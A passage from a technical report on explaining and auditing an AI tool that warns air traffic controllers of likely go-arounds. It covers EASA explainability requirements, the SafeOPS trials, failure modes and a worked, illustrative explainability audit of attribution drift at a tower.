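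The *level of abstraction* is the amount of detail in an explanation. EASA wants it to depend on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system, and reasons that a user who trusts the system may accept less detail. This reasoning is doubtful for a safety control, because a controller who trusts the system too much would then get the least information to help them notice an error. EASA also wants users to be able to adjust the detail where the system allows customisation. Several controllers use the same desk in a day, so the tower's display should return to a short default explanation at each handover.

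For *timeliness*, EASA distinguishes explanations given before the operation from those given before, during or after a particular decision. It calls the first kind latent explainability, where users learn in training how the system works and later use that knowledge to interpret its outputs. EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation when the situation is time-critical, but it also wants short-term tactical information to come before the decision. Situations in the tower are time-critical and call for short-term tactical information, so a reasonable compromise would be to give a two-word reason with the warning and a full explanation after the landing.

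Under EXP-17, the applicant should ensure that the explanation is *valid*, but EASA proposes no way to show this. As a test, the tower could require that the warning disappear when the supplier resets the named factor to its normal value. In the earlier example with the readable formula, an 8-knot tailwind, 160 knots and 320 feet above the path gave a probability of 0.33. Resetting the speed to 140 knots gives 0.08, and removing the extra height gives 0.09. Both are below the warning threshold of 0.30, so "fast" and "high" are each valid reasons. "Tailwind" is also valid, and the display should name the reasons that the controller can check most easily.

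A display can meet some of these requirements and still fail as a whole. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a model's explainability, the explanation specialists derive from it, and the interface that presents that explanation for a particular task. The supplier's data scientists might calculate the credits correctly, but a designer might put the reason where it covers another aircraft's label. The tower therefore needs human factors staff to assess the finished display as well as data scientists to check the model.

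### What SafeOPS tested with controllers

The SafeOPS project developed a prototype similar to the tower's tool, meant to predict pilot-initiated go-arounds and warn the controller. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership that funded the project, lists the German air traffic service DFS and the airlines Iberia and Pegasus among the participants.

Beller, Özer and colleagues (2023) describe the trial as a first step towards assessing the tool's operational effect. Air traffic controllers handled traffic in a low-fidelity simulation, and the researchers looked for new tactics that the predictions made possible. According to SafeOPS's *Impact Evaluation of an Ai-driven Decision Support Tool*, a poster on the results, correct predictions improved safety if they came before the preceding departure was cleared for take-off. Correct predictions also lowered the controllers' overall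 and peak workload, while false ones raised both and reduced capacity.

The balance therefore depends on how often the warnings are right. According to the poster, the SafeOPS prototype has a precision of about 87 per cent, so about 13 of every 100 warnings would be false. At the tower, only 24 of 124 warnings are correct, so about 81 of every 100 are false. A tower that cited SafeOPS as evidence of lower workload would be applying the result to a tool with about six times the proportion of false warnings.

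The trial results concern predictions and do not isolate the effect of explaining them, so they can't show whether explanations improved decisions, only made controllers accept more warnings, or added workload. In SafeOPS, Beller, Humm and colleagues used SHAP to explain single predictions at 2 nautical miles from the runway, and suggested that it could show controllers in real time why the model predicted a go-around. At that distance, an aircraft flying at 140 knots is about 51 seconds from the runway, and the *Integrated Risk Framework* notes that controllers might not have time to look at the causes when traffic is heavy. The controllers still wanted to know the causes to better understand how the tool works. SafeOPS's *Risk Framework for AI-based predictions* therefore recommends making the display of causes optional. It also recommends showing only highly probable go-arounds and predicting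 further ahead.

In early workshops, some controllers told the project they would be happy with a simpler tool that quickly and reliably detected a go-around that had already begun. Pilots fly and navigate before they communicate, so the radio call comes late, and in poor visibility the controller may not immediately notice the climb on radar. A detector needs almost no explanation, because the controller can confirm that the aircraft is climbing. However, it gives less time to plan, and its alert may come too late to prevent a conflict with a departure already in the air. Beller and colleagues still made it their first guideline that applicants should look for solutions without AI, and the tower should do this before paying for an explanation display.

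### Cockpit aids that display their reasoning

Pilots often have minutes rather than seconds to choose a diversion airport, so a longer explanation can be useful. AVweb reported in September 2026 that FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial, was one of ten finalists in a competition run by EASA. The system is meant to help crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. The company says that crews should be able to trace the system's reasoning and that the pilot remains the decision-maker. AVweb's report describes these aims but gives no results from trials with pilots.

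EASA's list of useful content suits this kind of aid better than it suits the tower's tool. An aid that ranks airports may weigh risk against cost, and a crew that sees only the ranking could mistake the cheapest option for the safest. EASA also wants both pilots to know which weather source the system used, since sources can differ. If a language model writes the reasons, they may omit what influenced the answer, as discussed earlier.

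Keeping the pilot as the decision-maker does not guarantee an independent decision. A crew that reads a fluent argument for one airport may stop looking for reasons against it. One possible control is to have the crew name a preferred airport before the decision aid displays its ranking. This takes time, so it would suit a diversion for a sick passenger better than one for smoke in the cabin.

### Three failures and their controls

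An explanation can be faithful to the model and still make a wrong warning look plausible. Suppose the wind feed freezes at a 12-knot tailwind while the real tailwind drops to 3 knots. An aircraft approaches at 150 knots, 240 feet above the standard path. The readable formula gives a probability of 0.31, enough for a warning, and the display names the tailwind as the reason. With the real wind, the probability would be 0.03. The controller's wind display doesn't reveal the error, because it uses the same feed and also shows 12 knots. Holding a departure on the runway in response to the warning would force a needless go-around, as described earlier.

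Displaying the age of the wind reading would help, and the tool should withhold its prediction when the reading is more than two minutes old, the limit the supplier assumed. Neither measure catches a sensor that keeps sending a wrong value with a new time stamp, so the tower also needs a second wind source. The tower can limit the harm from a false warning to a delay by using the warning only for departures still waiting beside the runway.

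A correct explanation can take too long to read. The warning appears when the arrival is at 4 nautical miles. If the controller has to decide about the departure before the arrival reaches 3 miles, there are about 26 seconds. Suppose the controller needs 3 seconds to notice the warning, 2 to read "fast, high", 4 to check the radar and 4 to instruct the departing crew, for a total of 13. If the controller instead has to read an attribution chart that takes 20 seconds, the total is 31, which is too long. Live data processing could take up more of the time. Beller, Humm and colleagues prepared their data only offline, and they advise applicants to set requirements for real-time computation. A 10-second delay would leave the controller 16 seconds, which is still enough for the short reason.

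The warning should therefore appear without waiting for its explanation, and the detailed chart should stay hidden until the aircraft has landed or gone around. Predicting at 6 miles would add about 51 seconds, but more warnings would probably be false because an aircraft that is fast at 6 miles can still slow down. The tower also needs a rule for when a controller understands the warning only after clearing the departure for take-off. A prediction alone should not be a reason to cancel that clearance. SafeOPS identified cancelling take-off clearances as a hazard because an aircraft that brakes at high speed may run off the runway.

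**A confidence display that users learn to ignore.** The tower's tool gives 1,240 warnings a year, of which 240 are correct. If the display shows "80%" and most of those aircraft land, controllers will learn that the number means little. Suppose they come to ignore a fraction f of the correct warnings. With the earlier figures (300 go-arounds a year, a miss rate of 20 per cent and one loss of separation per 150 unwarned go-arounds), the expected number of losses per year is

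300 × (0.2 + 0.8f) / 150 = 0.4 + 1.6f

This reaches the tower's limit of one when controllers ignore 37.5 per cent of the correct warnings, or about 22 per cent with the conservative miss rate of 36 per cent from the earlier section. The tower can use the lower figure as its threshold for action.

The first control is to correct the probabilities (see the section on confidence levels), but a well-calibrated tool may still give many false warnings. SafeOPS's advice to show only highly probable go-arounds would reduce false warnings but miss more go-arounds. Suppose a higher threshold cuts false warnings from 1,000 to 250 a year and detection from 80 to 65 per cent. About 44 per cent of warnings would then be correct, up from 19 per cent, but the expected losses would rise to 0.7 even if controllers obeyed every warning. The higher threshold is safer only if controllers would ignore more than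 about 19 per cent of the correct warnings at the lower threshold.

### What training and simulator trials can check

Controllers can use training to learn the causes they have no time to study during an approach. Beller, Humm and colleagues recommend covering the model's expected behaviour, what counts as appropriate advice, and what can happen when people rely on it too much. Under EASA's EXP-18, training and instructions should also include procedures for the outputs of the input and confidence monitors. At the tower, controllers should practise returning to the holding rule when the display shows "no prediction".

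Before the tool enters service, the tower can use a simulator to check how long controllers take to read the display, whether they can say what it means, and what they do when the wind reading is wrong. Beller and colleagues list objective measures, such as errors and response times, and subjective measures, such as trust and satisfaction. The safety argument should be based on the objective measures. The tower also needs to compare each display with the warning alone, because otherwise it can't separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

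MAHALO, a European project on AI advice for resolving conflicts between aircraft, treated the transparency of the advice separately from its similarity to the controller's own way of working. This distinction is worth copying, since controllers may accept advice simply because they would have done the same, whatever the explanation. ARTIMATION, another project in the same programme, worked on visual explanations for controllers. A test of such visuals for the tower should include go-arounds without a warning, because a display can improve controllers' decisions about warnings and still make them too confident when there is none.

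The earlier simulator example made half the warnings faulty, which would make any controller suspicious. If one in 20 is faulty, the trial needs 800 warnings to include 40 faulty ones. At ten warnings an hour, that takes 80 hours, or four hours for each of 20 controllers. The trial can then test how controllers respond to an unexpected fault. But ten warnings an hour is still far above the real rate of three or four a day, so the trial can't show how controllers will behave after a year of mostly false warnings.

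Trials with people also cannot measure the risk of rare accidents. Beller, Özer and colleagues (2024), in *Subset Simulation Based Operational Risk Assessment of Procedures for Go-Around Handling*, note that the earlier work included only a very limited number of controller simulations, and present a computational method for estimating the risk of separation infringements and traffic alarms. Subset simulation breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps and multiplies their probabilities. If one run in ten brings two aircraft within 5 miles, one in ten of those within 4, and one in ten of those within 3, the probability of coming within 3 miles is 0.1³, or one in 1,000. At each stage, the computer generates new runs from those in which the aircraft came closest, so it needs far fewer runs than it would by simply repeating the simulation.

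The analyst still has to specify how the simulated controllers respond to warnings. If they obey every warning, the simulation gives 0.4 expected losses a year for the tower. If they ignore three in ten correct warnings, it gives about 0.9. The analyst can take a starting value for the fraction ignored from the human trial, but the tower will have to measure it again once controllers have worked with the tool for some months.

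## Explainability audits of systems in service

Once controllers are using the go-around tool, the airport keeps changing around it. Airlines replace their fleets, new noise rules move arrivals to other runways, and the supplier sends updates. The tower approved the tool on certain assumptions about these things, and it needs a way to find out when one of them no longer holds. One way is an explainability audit, a planned, repeatable check that compares explanations of a system's behaviour with its documented assumptions and safety objectives. In a safety management system, it would be part of safety assurance. (All figures for the tower and its tool are again illustrative.)

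Explainability audits overlap with three other activities. In performance monitoring, staff count how often the outputs are right. In a compliance audit, they check whether people followed the rules and procedures. In an accident investigation, investigators work backwards from one event. If the tool begins to miss go-arounds on one runway, the overall performance figures may not reveal the problem for months, because go-arounds are so rare. A compliance auditor may find that the tower held every monthly review on time, and investigators start work only after something has gone wrong. An explainability auditor would check whether the model still arrives at its probabilities in the way the tower assumed when it approved the tool.

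Company auditors faced a similar choice when accounting moved to computers. According to *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020), auditors in the 1950s kept to manual procedures and audited "around the computer". After a scandal at the Equity Funding Corporation in the 1970s and a new US law on corrupt practices, companies built more controls into their accounting systems, and auditors had more reason to examine the systems themselves. A control tower that only counts correct warnings is likewise not examining the system that produces them.

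### A proposal built from existing duties

No aviation regulator appears to require an explainability audit by that name. Part 5 and Annex 19 require organisations to monitor their risk controls but do not mention model explanations. The monitoring and recording objectives in Issue 02 of EASA's Concept Paper do not require an audit of explanations. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA suggests that authorities ask how an organisation will detect data drift, degraded performance and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but it does not prescribe a method.

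European rules may become more specific. EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07, its first proposed AI rules, does not mention explainability audits of systems in service. However, the agency told Halldale that organisations would have to define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations and keep traceable records. In the same article, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, asks for periodic reassessment of AI systems. Comments on the proposal closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to them. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* lists continuous monitoring among the priorities of the guidance that the FAA and EASA are developing.

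The audit described below is therefore a proposal, though most of its parts are already required or recommended. Flight Safety Foundation's discussion paper, for example, recommends version control, drift monitoring, scheduled post-deployment reviews, triggers for retraining and criteria for retiring a model. An explainability audit adds a comparison between explanations and assumptions, which is worth the effort only if it reveals problems that the other checks miss or find too late.

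### What EASA expects systems to monitor and record

Under EXP-05 in Issue 02, the system should be able to monitor whether its inputs stay within the operational design domain (ODD), in both range and distribution. A single landing approach is enough to check range, but checking distribution takes many. For example, if a tenth of the approaches to a runway had a tailwind in the training data and half do now, the distribution has changed, even though each approach is within limits.

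EXP-06 applies the same idea to outputs, which should stay within specified performance boundaries. The go-around tool cannot determine at the time whether a warning is right, but a monitor can count its warnings. The tower should get three or four a day, so 15 in a day would suggest a fault. Once the aircraft have landed or gone around, the monitor can also count the misses. EXP-08 includes the monitor's results in the recorded data, so an analyst can see afterwards which check led the tool to display "no prediction".

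EXP-09 asks for the means to record and retrieve the operational data needed to explain, after the event, how the system behaved and how it interacted with its user. EASA distinguishes three uses of these data:

| Use | Who carries it out | Purpose | In the tower example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety management | The organisation using the system | To assess whether operations are safe and mitigations work | Staff track missed go-arounds and whether controllers hold departures after a warning |
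| Continuous safety assessment | The applicant | To detect deviations from expected behaviour, including drift of the inputs away from the ODD assumptions | The supplier compares winds and runway use with the training data |
| Official safety investigation | Accident investigators | To reconstruct what happened and prevent a recurrence, without establishing individual responsibility | Investigators establish whether a warning was on the screen when the controller cleared the departure |

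For the first two uses, the records should show what each deviation was, when it happened and, where applicable, how severe it was. They should also let analysts reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs and follow trends over longer periods. Recording should start no later than the system does and continue while it operates. Investigators also need to identify when communication between the system and its user broke down, which EASA notes may require voice recordings or images of the user's workstation. Unlike a tower system, an airborne system needs crashworthy memory.

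In many cases, EASA prefers that the system send its data to a dedicated recorder. For an airline, EASA gives flight data monitoring as an example of the first use, since some operators of large aeroplanes must already run such a programme within their SMS. EASA's *Executive Director Decision 2025/020/R* (2025) amended the guidance on these programmes to make them more effective. An airline could therefore add a cockpit AI system's parameters to a process its analysts already know.

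EXP-09 does not list the version of the model that produced the output, or the attribution method and baseline the supplier used, but auditors need all three to recalculate an explanation. For the tower's tool, all this fits into about a kilobyte per approach, or 100 megabytes a year. A landing system that processes 100 images of 2 megabytes on every approach would produce 20 terabytes over the same number of approaches. If its operator keeps only a sample, it should keep every approach with a known error and choose the rest at random.

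### Preparing the audit

The auditors first write down their questions and which results would count as a problem. At the tower, they ask whether the runway identifier's share of the attribution exceeds the 20 per cent limit in the hazard record, and whether the tool still warns of at least 80 per cent of go-arounds on each runway. They also fix a baseline: the approved model, the attribution method with all its settings, a reference set of 2,000 recorded approaches (500 for each landing direction), and the results for that set at approval.

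Raji and colleagues argue that people take an audit seriously when the auditors follow an established process. They cite surveys of tax audits, which found that a fixed, vetted method was among the most effective ways to get companies to respect the results. They also warn that checklists of yes-or-no questions encourage people to tick boxes. Asking which input received the most credit on each runway, and why, would be better than asking whether the explanations are satisfactory.

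The auditors next draw a sample from recent operations. A computer can calculate the credits for every approach, but people have time to examine only a few hundred, so the auditors should choose more cases where an error would matter most. They might take every missed go-around, then 100 tailwind approaches and 100 others for each runway. A plain average would be misleading because tailwind approaches are over-represented, so the auditors have to average each group separately and weight it by its share of real traffic.

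They then feed the recorded readings into the archived model and check that it gives the recorded probability. A mismatch may come from a wrong version number, an undocumented update or a faulty log. Suppose the tool uses wind readings in tenths of a knot, but the log rounds them to whole knots. For an approach with a tailwind of 7.5 knots, the readable formula from earlier sections gives just under 0.30 and no warning, but an auditor who enters the logged 8 knots gets 0.33 and a warning. Until the team resolves such differences, any explanation it calculates may describe an output the tool never produced.

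The auditors also need to check fidelity, using the methods in the section on safety evidence. If the output often does not change as the explanations imply, they should stop using the credits and rely on direct tests alone.

Finally, the auditors compare the explanations with the documented assumptions, allowing for chance. Four inputs, four landing directions and two wind conditions give 32 average shares. If the auditors investigated every share outside its 95 per cent range, and the 32 were independent, they would have an 81 per cent chance (1 − 0.95³²) of finding at least one deviation even if nothing had changed. They can use a stricter limit, or draw a second sample for any share that looks wrong and check whether the deviation persists.

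### Two comparisons for a frozen model

Flight Safety Foundation's paper warns that models may degrade over time as operations change. People often call this drift, but the tower's network itself does not change between updates. EASA told Halldale that it does not currently permit learning during operation in certified environments. Developers retrain the model offline and introduce updates through a controlled change process.

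Attribution drift is a change over time in how an attribution method divides credit among a model's inputs. If the model is frozen, the drift must come from a change in operations or in the attribution method. Auditors can separate the possible causes with two comparisons. After each update, they recalculate the credits for the same approaches in the fixed reference set, so any difference comes from the model or the attribution method. They also calculate the credits for a live sample at regular intervals. If the model and the method have not changed, any difference beyond sampling error comes from operations.

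Auditors can easily overlook the attribution method. If the supplier uses the version of SHAP that averages over typical approaches, and refreshes those approaches every month, the credits can change even when the model has not. In the earlier example of a model that ignored the runway identifier, the identifier's credit of 0.075 would fall to zero if the airport spread its tailwind arrivals evenly over all runways. The auditors might then report that the model had stopped depending on the runway, when it had never depended on it. They should therefore keep the set of typical approaches fixed. If the supplier has to change the method, it should first apply the new method to the old model, so that the auditors can tell the effect of the new method from the effect of a change in the model.

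### A rise from 18 to 38 per cent

Suppose the supplier improves its model until, as the tower required, it warns of 62 of the 68 test go-arounds after the runway identifier is changed. On approaches to runway 36, the identifier receives an average of 18 per cent of the credit, below the ceiling of 20 per cent. The tower approves this version and ends the old rule of holding departures in a tailwind. The rule still applies on runway 18, where the tool continues to display "no prediction".

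A year later, new noise rules move most tailwind arrivals from runway 27 to runway 36. In the first month, runway 36 takes 1,000 arrivals, 600 of them with a tailwind above 5 knots. The tool's overall accuracy is 98.9 per cent, the same as the month before. But in the live sample, the identifier's average share on runway 36 is 38 per cent, with a margin of error of about 2 points, while its share for the reference set is still 18 per cent. Neither the model nor the attribution method has changed, so the difference must come from the new traffic.

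The auditors next split the approaches by wind. With a tailwind, the identifier receives 54 per cent of the credit on average, and otherwise 14 per cent. These two figures are the same in the reference set and the live sample. Only the mix has changed, since tailwind approaches made up 10 per cent of the reference set for runway 36 and now make up 60 per cent of its traffic:

change in average share = (0.60 − 0.10) × 54 + (0.40 − 0.90) × 14 = 27 − 7 = 20 points

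The dependence was therefore already there when the tower approved the tool. It did not show in the average for runway 36 because so few of the approaches had a tailwind. It was missed partly because the team had applied the ceiling to each landing direction but not separately to tailwind approaches.

The auditors look at single cases because an input's share does not show whether it raises or lowers the probability. In one tailwind approach that ended in a go-around, the tailwind, speed and height together add 0.26 to the average prediction of 0.05, and the runway identifier subtracts 0.30, which leaves a probability of 0.01 and no warning. The identifier's share is 0.30/0.56, or about 54 per cent. The model seems to have learned from many uneventful headwind landings that runway 36 is safe.

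The tool warned of three of the six tailwind go-arounds on runway 36 that month. This alone proves little, because a tool that still caught 80 per cent would catch three or fewer out of six about one time in ten. The supplier therefore changes only the runway identifier, from 36 to 27, in the three missed cases. The tool now warns of all three, which confirms that the identifier suppressed the warnings.

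The approval test had not revealed this, even though it included runway 36. The 68 test cases came from runway 27, where aircraft had been unusually high and fast before they went around, and their height and speed readings outweighed the effect of the identifier. Aircraft on runway 36 follow a different path and give less extreme readings at 4 miles.

The team then estimates the risk. At this rate, runway 36 will have 72 tailwind go-arounds a year, and in the tower's records one tailwind go-around in 50 led to a loss of separation. If half of the 72 come without a warning, the tower should expect 0.72 losses of separation a year from those 36 and about 0.11 from all other go-arounds. The total of 0.83 is about twice the previous figure of 0.4 but still meets the target of fewer than one per 100,000 approaches. But the miss rate of one half is based on only six cases, and the true rate could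 be as high as 85 per cent (95 per cent confidence), which would raise the total to about 1.3 losses a year. The team restores the holding rule for tailwinds on runway 36 while the supplier works on the model.

A monitor of the kind described in EXP-05 would have detected the change without explanations, because the proportion of tailwind approaches on runway 36 rose from 10 to 60 per cent. The tower should have such a monitor, but a new airline or an unusually warm summer could also trigger it, and most changes in an airport's traffic do not affect the tool. The credits help the team decide which reports to investigate first. They are also available for all 600 tailwind approaches, whereas only six of those approaches had an outcome that could reveal a miss.

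### Tying the ceiling to missed go-arounds

The share can also rise above the ceiling when nothing is wrong. On a calm day, all the credits are tiny. If the runway identifier receives 0.002 and each of the other three inputs 0.001, its share is 40 per cent, although the probability of a go-around is close to the average and no warning depends on these credits. A month of light winds could push the average share above 20 per cent without making the tool less safe.

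The opposite error, in which the attributions stay the same while the tool's performance declines, is more dangerous. Suppose several airlines start requiring crews to go around if the approach is not stable at 1,000 feet, instead of 500, and the tower's go-arounds rise from 300 to 450 a year. Aircraft 4 miles out look the same as before, so the readings, the probabilities and the credits do not change, and the runway identifier's share stays at 18 per cent. But if the tool warns of only 20 per cent of the additional 150 go-arounds, it misses 180 a year instead of 60. At one loss of separation per 150 unwarned go-arounds, the expected number of losses rises from 0.4 to 1.2 a year. An audit of attributions alone would not detect this, because the credits describe only the model, and the change is in the relationship between the readings and the outcome.

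The credits also don't show whether the wind feed has frozen, the model lacks an input, or controllers have stopped paying attention to the warnings. Flight Safety Foundation's paper recommends automated alerts for delayed or incomplete data, which would detect some faults in the wind feed. To find the other problems, tower staff have to check what happened to the aircraft.

The team should therefore treat a breach of the ceiling as a reason to examine warnings, and decide what to do by considering both results:

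| Runway identifier's share | Go-arounds with a warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 20 per cent or less | At least 80 per cent | Continue to use the tool |
| Above 20 per cent | At least 80 per cent | Continue, find the cause and reconsider the ceiling |
| 20 per cent or less | Below 80 per cent | Restrict the tool and look for causes that the credits cannot show |
| Above 20 per cent | Below 80 per cent, or too few cases to tell | Restrict the tool until further tests settle the question |

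Missed go-arounds, meaning those that happened without a warning, are a better outcome for this purpose than false warnings, because a false warning can cause the go-around it predicts and then appear correct.

### Correcting the tool and approving the change

The supplier adds the recent approaches to runway 36 to its training data and trains a new version. To approve it, the tower needs evidence that the new version has solved the problem without creating another. The auditors calculate the identifier's share on runway 36 for both versions and both sets of approaches:

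| Version | Reference set | Live sample after the noise rules |
|---|---|---|
| Approved version | 18% | 38% |
| Retrained version | 15% | 17% |

The columns differ because of operations, and the rows differ because of the new model. The retrained version is much less sensitive to the change in traffic. The team also applies the ceiling to tailwind approaches separately, as it should have done from the start, and finds a share of 19 per cent, down from 54 per cent in the old version.

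The new shares do not show that the tool now gives the warnings it should. To test this, the tower needs tailwind go-arounds on runway 36 that the supplier did not use for training. Six occur each month, so five months would provide about 30. The new version would have to warn of at least 28 of the 30 to show with 95 per cent confidence that its true warning rate is above 80 per cent. It can run during those months without displaying anything, while controllers hold departures. The Flight Safety Foundation's paper similarly suggests running an AI tool alongside existing methods before people rely on it more.

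Because there are so few go-arounds, the supplier will be tempted to improve the model with the ones the tower wants to keep for the test. The reference set is also vulnerable. If the supplier adjusts each new version until its shares on those 2,000 approaches look right, the set gradually becomes less useful as a check. The tower should withhold part of the set from the supplier, and add new approaches when operations change while keeping the old ones.

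The team could have done some of this work before the noise rules took effect. A new runway allocation is the kind of change for which an organisation under Part 5 would carry out safety risk management. Tower controllers knew how traffic would move, and the reference set already contained the shares of 54 and 14 per cent. With 60 per cent of the approaches in a tailwind, the expected share was 0.6 × 54 + 0.4 × 14, or 38 per cent. The team could have calculated this before any aircraft used the new allocation, and kept the holding rule on runway 36 from the first day. The method works whenever the model stays frozen and the reference set has enough approaches of each kind. Of all the uses of an explainability audit, this one probably takes the least effort and has the best chance of preventing harm.

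### Who should carry out the audit

The supplier knows the model best but also has the strongest interest in a good result. The tower bears the risk, with less technical knowledge. Raji and colleagues describe a comparable trade-off. External auditors are less affected by a company's internal concerns but may see only a model's outputs, while internal auditors can examine intermediate models and training data. Raji and colleagues propose that a dedicated team of employees carry out internal audits using a framework called SMACTR. Each stage produces documents that outside auditors can then use.

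The tower cannot use their framework unchanged. The framework is for auditing a product against ethical principles, such as fairness, before launch, when the company can still abandon it. The tower needs an audit against safety objectives that continues while the system is in service. The supplier and the tower are also separate organisations, so an "internal" audit by the supplier is external to the tower, which depends on the result.

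One solution is to divide the work so that neither side can determine the result alone. The tower's safety staff choose the approaches and withhold the outcomes from the supplier. The supplier calculates the probabilities and credits, and the tower repeats some of the calculations. For a model with four readings, the tower can do this without access to the weights, as long as the supplier provides a copy of the frozen model that the tower can run but not open. Four inputs have 16 subsets, so averaging over 100 typical approaches for each subset takes 1,600 model runs per explanation, or 320,000 for a sample of 200 approaches. A laptop can do that in seconds.

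The tower could not use that copy to find out why the model treats runway 36 as safe, because the answer depends on the training data, which suppliers often regard as a trade secret. A third party, such as a test laboratory, could examine the data under a confidentiality agreement and report only the number of approaches for each runway and wind condition. The 2026 EASA paper also suggests that aviation authorities ask what documentation and audit access they need, what they can review directly, and what may need independent assessment.

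The tower has the most influence over access before it signs the contract. In its paper, Flight Safety Foundation advises organisations to agree on data rights, model transparency, continued monitoring and an exit strategy with their vendors. For the go-around tool, the contract should also require notice of every update, including updates to the attribution method, and access to old versions for as long as investigators might need them. If the supplier replaced the model and deleted the previous version, investigators could not audit a warning that the previous version had missed.

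The person in the tower who recommended buying the tool should not lead the audit. A small tower may have nobody else with the right skills, but several towers that use the same tool could share an auditor and learn from each other's results. If the runway identifier's share rises at one airport after a change of allocation, the others can check their own figures before making a similar change.

### How often, and at what cost

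The fault on runway 36 raised the expected losses of separation from 0.40 to 0.83 a year. If the tower audited the tool once a year, a fault that began at a random time would last six months on average and add about 0.2 expected losses. With an audit every three months, it would last about six weeks and add 0.05. These figures assume that the auditors find the fault at the first audit after it begins and that nothing else reveals it sooner.

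Most of the cost of an audit is staff time. Calculating the credits for a month's traffic takes minutes, but replaying 60 approaches at 20 minutes each takes 20 hours. Including data extraction and the report, an audit without surprises might take one person a week, or four weeks a year if done quarterly. An investigation like the one for runway 36 would take longer. Raji and colleagues call auditing "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical". A tower trying to save money could easily drop the replays and keep only the charts.

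The tower would do better to save on routine work by having a computer calculate the shares every month and asking people to look only when a share crosses a limit, with a full audit once a year. It should also run an audit for events such as a planned runway closure, a new type of aircraft, a replacement wind sensor, a software update or a loss of separation. The Flight Safety Foundation's paper likewise combines scheduled reviews with validation after significant changes to operations or data.

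Explainability audits take more work for systems that process images, because each explanation requires far more computation and a person may need to look at every picture. Such a system may also have thousands of operators in many countries, so its supplier can collect rare failures much faster than any one airline. Most of the audit therefore probably belongs in the supplier's continuous safety assessment, with independent checks of the method and a sample of the results.

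### Experience with approved systems

The first approved systems should show whether such audits are practical. Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that the first AI applications might be in runway overrun alerting, which warns crews that they may not be able to stop on the runway, and then in traffic detection. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* cites Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, as saying that a traffic detection system might be certified early in 2026, with continuous safety assessment once in service. As of October 2026, there seems to be no public confirmation that EASA has approved either kind of system.

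There also appear to be no published results from an explainability audit of an approved aviation system in service. The procedure above has therefore not been tested in practice, and its costs and benefits at a real tower could be quite different. Early experience will probably come from systems that only assist people. Halldale quotes Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, as saying that EASA does not expect approvals at Level 2 or 3A before 2035.

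A system that detects other aircraft in camera images would need a different version of the audit, because it has no single input like the runway identifier whose share of the credit the auditors could follow. They could measure how much of the credit falls on the detected aircraft and how much on the sky and clouds around it, but a ceiling on the background's share would be weak evidence because attribution methods were close to guessing on images in the tests by Bilodeau and colleagues. The auditors could learn more by editing the aircraft out of recorded images and checking that the detection disappears, then placing the same aircraft against other skies and checking that the detection returns. To check the outcome, they could compare the detections with the positions that other aircraft broadcast by radio. That comparison leaves out aircraft without a transmitter, such as some gliders,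 which may be the ones pilots most need the system to detect.
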